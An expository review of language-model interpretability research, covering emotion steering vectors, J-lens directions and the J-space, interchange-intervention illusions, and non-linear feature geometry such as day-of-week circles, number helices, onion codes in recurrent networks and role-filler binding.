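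Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared what a direction predicts on unmodified inputs with the effect of steering with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations for each emotion to get its vector. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

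Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of half the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's natural activation tracked the scores. This pattern is better evidence than a single successful steering vector, because vectors that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce it.

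Here, "emotion" means a concept that affects the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Does the vector match its name?

A steering vector can change the intended behaviour and still represent something else. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model with vectors for five traits, including autonomy, tool use and deference. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The autonomy vector had a slightly larger effect on the measure of tool use than on that of autonomy (1.00 against 0.94 standard deviations).

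The vectors changed the model's tool calls in different ways, though. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the calls ran code, up from none, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. The study concludes that the vectors share one "agency" component and have smaller effects specific to each trait. Testing each vector only on its own trait would not have revealed the shared component.

Different directions can also control the same behaviour. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models with vectors for broad moral concerns and with directions from sparse autoencoders, then measured the effect on their answers to a questionnaire. The sparse autoencoder directions had a larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept.

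Even a direction with the right meaning may not explain why a model behaves as it does. *Social Priors* (2026) studied how training on descriptions of AI users changed models' trust and cooperation. Strong steering along emotion directions could affect the models' responses, but it didn't explain the effect of the training. That would require showing that training changed the activations along those directions and that reversing the change removed the effect.

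### A privileged set of directions

The experiments so far start with a concept that the researchers chose. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to get a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The *J-lens vector* for token $t$ at layer $l$ is

$$v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$$

where $J_l$ is the average effect of that layer's stream on the final stream, and $u_t$ is the token's unembedding row, adjusted for normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes $v_t$ as the steepest steering direction: on average over contexts, a small step along it raises the token's score faster than an equally long step in any other direction. What counts as equally long depends on the coordinates. In the earlier terms, $v_t$ is a reading direction that researchers also use for writing.

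Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It isn't a subspace. For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and we may use only one at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin, although the vectors span the plane. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

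To replace one concept with another, the researchers write the activation as a combination of the two J-lens vectors plus a remainder at right angles to both, and exchange the two coefficients. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation is (5, 4, 7). The coefficients are 2 and 5, and the remainder is (0, 0, 7). Exchanging them gives

$$5\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (6.2, 1.6, 7)$$

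Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant" in this way, it answered "6", although neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

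Swapping the animal vectors took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the number vectors directly. This fits a computation that first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" vector already contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap also worked for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps of number words often failed. Failures were most common when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

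### Does the stream have functional parts?

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space works like a shared workspace that many parts of the model write to and read from. They take the idea from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of how information becomes available throughout the brain. The whole residual stream is already a shared channel, so they are claiming that the model uses some of its contents differently from the rest.

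To test this, the researchers estimated a vector for each unstated intermediate concept from average activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping this component changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

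Some of this contrast is expected because the J-space is built from J-lens vectors, the directions with the largest average effects on output tokens. An experiment on Spanish passages is harder to explain this way. When the model had to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. So the model had information about the passage's language that the swap didn't change, and it used this information for some tasks and the J-space for others.

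Deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each position showed a similar split between tasks. The strongest form of the deletion brought accuracy on the multi-step questions close to zero but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions.

The weights provide further evidence. At their peak, MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-lens vectors between positions. In one test, the researchers added a concept's vector to the prompt and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Disabling the 1% of heads that copied J-lens vectors best reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce them. In ordinary text, disabling the copying heads changed the top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions,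 compared with 2% for the random heads.

Elhage and colleagues showed that components could use separate channels. These experiments suggest that trained models also have a common format for information that many components need, which the algebra of the stream doesn't predict. The boundary is only approximate. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the workspace incompletely, and they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the workspace. Their main experiments were on Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model but doesn't replicate the interventions.

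### Unreliable steering and unusual activations

Steering often works on average but fails on particular prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, and that for some concepts it was often the opposite of what was intended. The model may still use the direction on other inputs, because later layers respond non-linearly and a property may matter for only some prompts. But an average effect can't support a claim about every prompt.

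Steering can also produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as a typical activation. If such a vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy, but became incoherent and full of garbled profanity when steered towards anger. A model in this state may not be using the direction as it normally does, even though its output has the intended emotion.

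Testing random directions of the same size and checking whether the effect grows smoothly with the intervention's strength can help separate a specific effect from general damage. Another approach is to intervene only to keep activations within their normal range. Lu and colleagues did this by limiting how far activations could move along the Assistant Axis, and they report that it reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading the models' abilities. This result is hard to attribute to extreme activations, since the intervention makes activations less extreme.

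In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than the steering methods tested. This result is useful for choosing a practical method, but it is weak evidence against models using linear directions. A prompt can change many features at many positions through the model's own computation, while a steering vector usually changes one feature. In the same benchmark, difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept.

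### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Swapping avoids extreme values along the chosen direction, but it can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a swap can produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use for the task.

In a simple example, a vector has three entries, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. The first entry tracks the property, but later layers don't use it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it affects the output but is zero on every normal input. The third carries the information that the model uses. Input A has the vector (2, 0, 1), which gives an output of 1, and input B has (−2, 0, −1), which gives −1.

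| Direction of the swap | A's new vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), ignored | (−2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), used | (2, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0), ignored and dormant combined | (0, −2, 1) | −1 |

Swapping along the combined direction in the last row gives exactly B's output, although the swap never changes the entry that the model uses. The swap works because the first entry differs between A and B, and part of that difference becomes a change in the dormant entry. A method such as DAS, which searches for any direction that changes the output, could choose this one.

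One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. If the model uses the direction, the swap should still work. In the example, removing that part leaves (0, 1, 0), and swapping along it has no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept as correct. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion, but the example shows that a successful swap isn't sufficient evidence that a model uses a direction.

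The problem affects some methods more than others. A difference in means can't include a dormant entry, because that entry has the same average in both groups. This makes the 17.4% in the sentiment experiment more reliable than DAS's 53.5%, although the larger figure may also reflect a better estimate of the true direction. Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS might overfit or produce unusual activations. J-lens vectors can also include a dormant entry, because they measure what the output is sensitive to. In the example, the J-lens vector is (0, 1, 1). A swap along it gives (2, −1, 0), which has the right output, but half of the change comes from the dormant entry.

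### Why restrict the search to linear directions?

If a linear swap fails, the model might still use the property in a non-linear form. We could look for that form by transforming the activations with a non-linear function, changing one of the new coordinates and transforming the result back. But Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any such function, we can match almost any network to almost any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification, a task those models couldn't do.

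A network with a single activation shows how this can happen. Its activation is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the input, and it answers "yes" if the activation is above 2.5. Suppose we claim that it really computes two yes-or-no variables, $p$ and $q$, and answers "yes" when they differ. We can write a lookup table to support the claim:

| Activation | $p$ | $q$ | Do they differ? | Network's answer |
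|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

Every intervention is consistent with the claim. For example, if the activation is 1 and we change $p$ from 0 to 1, we move to the row with $p$ = 1 and $q$ = 0, where the activation is 4 and the network outputs "yes". But the network only compares a number with a threshold, and the lookup table supplies the rest of the algorithm.

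A linear map can't do this, because $p$ alternates between 0 and 1 as the activation rises from 1 to 4, and a linear function of the activation can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. Requiring linearity therefore lets us reject the false claim. It also makes a successful swap more informative, because researchers have less freedom to build the answer into the map.

Requiring maps to be linear rules out arbitrary lookup tables. This is a reason to use linear maps in experiments, but it isn't evidence that models represent everything linearly. Other restrictions could also rule out lookup tables. For example, researchers could allow a curve or a circle, as long as its shape is simple and they specify it before testing the interventions.

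## Which features are not single directions?

Researchers can specify a simple shape such as a circle in advance, and trained networks do contain circles and other curves. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list six papers with counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Those papers, together with an older objection about structure, conflict with different claims:

| Claim | What seems to conflict with it |
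|---|---|
| Each feature has a single direction | Days of the week on a circle, numbers on a helix, line lengths on a curve |
| A dot product can read each feature | Recurrent networks that store a token's position as a size |
| A list of active features captures everything a vector represents | Facts about which property belongs to which object |

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a rough circle, and the months around another. An idealised version gives day number $\alpha$ the vector $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$:

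| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

Moving forward by two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, whichever day we start from. Applied to Saturday, it gives Monday:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

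Along a single direction, each day would be a number, and a linear map with a constant would have the form $x \mapsto ax + b$. If this map takes each day to the next, applying it seven times must return every day to itself. Seven steps multiply the difference between two days by $a^7$, so $a$ must be 1. Each step then adds $b$, so seven steps add $7b$, and $b$ must be 0. The map therefore leaves every day unchanged and can't take each day to the next.

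The circle also lets a single neuron pick out any day. The dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for the other days, so a threshold between those values isolates Wednesday. If the days lay on a line, one threshold could isolate only the first or last day. The circle isn't strictly necessary, though, because a non-linear layer could do calendar arithmetic on a line by subtracting 7 whenever the result passes Sunday.

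Any two unrelated features also take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is really one feature. They call it *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog exclude one another. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they use two scores:

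$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

$S$ is the smallest mutual information between the feature's parts over all rotations, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of inputs for which any single linear reading of the feature is close to zero. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$, as the circle of seven days does. If a day's first coordinate is 1, its second has to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so no linear reading is exactly zero for more than two of the seven days.

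Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by a combination of these scores. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

A model can represent the days of the week in a circle without using that circle to answer questions about days. Given 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. In the two larger models, the researchers changed the starting day's position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points throughout the circle's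 plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to produce the answer, but because the rest of the vector was averaged out, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a linear order, but their last digits repeat every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the vectors for 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as a generalised *helix*, a curve that circles round while moving along a line:

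$$h_a \approx C \left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^{\top}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a fixed matrix. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, we add their angles, 216 and 324 degrees. The total, 540 degrees, is the same angle as 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. This gives the last digit but not the tens. On the circle with period 100, the total is 342 degrees, the position of 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give the wrong last digit. Together, the two circles give the sum's approximate size and its last digit, much like the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for the same sum.

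Adding two angles requires multiplying their sines and cosines, since $\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, so a model can't do it by adding vectors and needs a non-linear step. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits.

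To test the helix fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the fitted vector for the number $a$ into a prompt with a different number and measured the increase in the logit of the answer for $a$. At the best layer, the logit rose by 7.21 with the fitted vector, 8.34 with the real vector, 6.13 with the real vector's main principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial curve. But the helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it leaves out some of what the models represent about numbers.

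### How Claude tracks the length of a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when a line will end from tokens alone, without seeing the layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 could read the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Even so, a single direction does not fully describe how the model represents the count, because the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

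Replacing the average vector for the true count, 42, with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to cause this. Deleting that part substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a straight line would give poor resolution. The model has to distinguish neighbouring counts, and placing 150 of them along one direction would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. Normalisation makes this worse because it keeps only a vector's direction, and the points on any straight line span at most 180 degrees. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve the problem but use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones mostly distinct.

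### How attention compares two positions on a curve

To see the end of a line coming, the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Suppose it stores both on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. A head's QK circuit can rotate the current count forward by 8 characters, or 16 degrees, before taking the dot product. For a line width of $k$ and a current count of $i$, the score is

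$$s(i, k) = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big)$$

This is 1 whenever 8 characters remain, whether the count is 42 and the width 50 or the count is 82 and the width 90. With only one direction for each quantity, the score for a given width would be a linear function of the count, so it could rise or fall steadily as the line filled up but couldn't peak when 8 characters remained.

The peak on a single circle is broad, and the score is still 0.72 with 30 characters left. If the model has a second circle that turns three times as fast, the average of the two scores is still 1 at 8 characters but falls to 0.03 at 30. The extra dimensions make the comparison more precise, but they also cause a small false peak, because the average rises again to 0.25 at 68 characters. Gurnee and colleagues found similar "ringing" in the real model, where similarity between counts falls with distance and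 then partly recovers.

In the residual stream, probes trained for each possible count and width had directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 when the count matched the width. After one head's query and key matrices transformed these directions, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Several heads use different offsets, and one head is not enough because the first gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

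Although the model calculates with curves, its final decision about whether to break the line is approximately linear. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

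### Where the shapes come from

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. For example, years form a line and colours form a loop. If a model gives each value its own direction, and nearby values have nearby directions, the vectors must form the same kind of shape, though it may be bent.

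They add the assumption that for values a small distance $\delta$ apart, cosine similarity falls with the square of the distance, roughly as $1 - c\,\delta^2$. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is then

$$\sqrt{2 - 2(1 - c\,\delta^2)} = \sqrt{2c}\;\delta$$

Length along the curve is therefore proportional to change in the concept, so ten years take up the same length anywhere in the century. In GPT-2 small, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

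Representing a value along a curve, rather than a straight line, lets a model read more functions of that value linearly. If a model stores only $z$, no dot product peaks at $z = 3$. If it stores $(z, z^2)$, the dot product with $(6, -1)$ is $6z - z^2$, which peaks there. This explains why a curve would be useful, but not how training would produce it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from the training text. They observe that the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two months, which measures how often they occur together relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. In simple word embeddings, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates their PMI. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Then the vectors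 (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), assigned to the seasons in order, have exactly these dot products and lie on a circle.

With twelve months, the vectors combine several circles, which go round once a year, twice a year and so on. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the size of the $n$th circle is proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far apart months can be and still tend to occur together. For $\sigma = 1$, the first three values are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The largest circle gives the months their overall shape, and the smaller ones add ripples. Historical years don't repeat, so the theory gives them an open, rippled curve. It also explains why linear probes can read dates from a curved representation, since a weighted sum of such waves can approximate a straight line.

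The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August. The theorems cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match measurements from large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

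Word embeddings do no calendar arithmetic, so a model can learn a circle without needing it for calculation. This makes GPT-2's unused circles less surprising. It also makes the shape of a representation, on its own, weak evidence for which algorithm a model uses. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues reporting that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, so even a model that represents its input as a circle may not compute by rotating it.

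### Position stored as size

A line, a circle and a helix all give different values different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that uses magnitude instead. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that keep everything they remember in a single vector, to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens.

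In a simplified version, token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the first three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) + 0.01\,(1, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The largest part is A, so the network outputs A and removes (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), in which B is largest, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. A single dot product cannot isolate the second token, because any direction that distinguishes A from B responds ten times as strongly to the first token.

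To test this account, they tried to replace one token in the stored sequence with another. The linear method swapped a separate subspace for each position, and the onion method added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for that position. The table shows how often each method worked.

| Size of the vector | Linear method | Onion method |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
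| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also worked on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. In the two smallest networks, a linear method based on pairs of neighbouring tokens failed too.

These networks are counterexamples to the claim that neural networks always store features in linearly readable form. But the example vector is still a sum of fixed vectors, such as 0.1 times (0, 1) for "B in second place". In Garg and colleagues' terms, it has linear representation without linear accessibility.

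There are reasons to doubt that transformers also use onion codes. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector, while a transformer keeps a vector for every token and can retrieve earlier ones with attention. The GRU's gates also shrink each new input more than the last, which gives the onion's layers their different scales, and the GRU removes each layer by feeding its own output back in. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion codes, since transformers pack very many features into a fairly small stream, but the researchers didn't test this. Normalisation wouldn't rule out onion codes, because it rescales the whole vector and preserves the ratios between the onion's layers.

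### Which property belongs to which object?

Suppose a model represents a scene by adding vectors for "green", "square", "blue" and "circle". A green square with a blue circle then has the same sum as a blue square with a green circle. The sum includes all four features but doesn't specify which colour belongs to which shape.

Models can track which attribute belongs to which entity by adding labels at separate token positions. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model attaches matching *binding ID vectors* to an entity and its attribute. According to *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), information about the order of the entity-attribute pairs lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and changing this information makes the model assign an entity a different attribute.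 Both results fit the linear representation hypothesis well, because the model adds the label as a vector.

A single vector that summarises a whole sentence needs another method. *Role-filler binding* combines each piece of content (the filler) with its place in the structure (the role) by multiplication. Let the colours be fillers, with green = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and the shapes be roles, with square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is the table of all products of their entries. The two scenes then have different sums:

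$$\text{green} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue} \otimes \text{square} + \text{green} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first matrix by the vector for "square" gives (1, 0), which is green, and multiplying the second matrix by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is blue.

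In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy propose that neural networks in general represent information this way, up to a linear map. They fitted this formula to several models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", where "actor" fills the subject role. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and over 60% at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

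They also show that the formula would explain why several existing methods work. If two sentences differ only in their subject, every other term cancels when we subtract their vectors, so the same change of subject always produces the same difference, as in word analogies. A linear probe for the subject does the same thing as multiplying by the vector for "square" in the example.

Role-filler binding is still close to linear representation, because "actor as subject", written out as a list of numbers, is one fixed vector, and the sentence is a sum of three such vectors. Binding adds the claim that these vectors are related, so that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler vector. A good fit is limited evidence for this claim, because if the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can give every pair an unrelated vector. A stricter test would leave "chef as object"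 out of the fitting and predict its vector from "chef as subject" and other fillers in the object role.

### Concepts as sets of attributes

Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis treats a concept such as "bird" as a region and also describes how concepts relate to one another. "Eagle" has the attributes of "bird" plus the ability to hunt. Each added attribute shrinks the region, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". The overlap of two regions represents the concept with both sets of attributes, and the smallest concept whose region contains both is their common generalisation.

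A concept that requires two conditions at once generally can't be a single direction with a threshold. Suppose "flying bird" requires both entries of a vector to be positive. Neither (6, −1) nor (−1, 6) qualifies, but the point halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), does. The halfway point's dot product with any direction is the average of the other two points' dot products, so it can't be above the threshold when both of the others are below it.

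Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a *lattice*, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have an overlap and a common generalisation. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a random one, so the theorem shows little about language models. Xiong also tested whether the lattice from a model's vectors matches a meaningful hierarchy, using five areas of WordNet, a database of word meanings. Xiong reports evidence that it does, though GPT-4o generated the attribute labels used as the correct answers.

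### Does the defence leave anything to test?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that circles and curves lie in linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues accept this and dispute only that every feature has one dimension. Modell and colleagues write the broader version as

$$x = \sum_f \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

where $\rho_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $v_f$ is a vector of length one that may vary within that feature's subspace.

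This excludes nothing by itself, but it becomes testable if we require that each feature's subspace be small, that changing one feature leave the others alone, and that lengthening the vector strengthen a feature without changing its value. The line-length curve meets the first requirement because it occupies only six dimensions of the residual stream. The GRUs' onion code fails the second because all positions share the same directions. A model that marked questions with long vectors and statements with short ones would fail the third.

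This version makes weaker predictions about steering, because a researcher has to know a feature's shape to steer it correctly. If each feature had one direction, adding Tuesday's vector minus Monday's should always move the day forward by one. On the circle, adding that difference to Wednesday gives about (−0.60, 1.76), which is at an angle of 109 degrees, much closer to Wednesday (103 degrees) than to Thursday (154 degrees).

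Another reply is that many directions can together cover a curve, each representing part of it. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features for the character count, such as one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

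But enough directions can approximate any curve, so a successful tiling isn't evidence that the model uses separate directions. Tiling also makes the description longer. If ten features tile each of two curves, describing how an attention head compares the curves takes up to 100 weights, while the geometric description needs one rotation. And we can't predict from a list of separate features what should lie between them. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the vector for the day moved towards Tuesday. We would expect this if the days lie on a circle, but not if they are seven unrelated directions.
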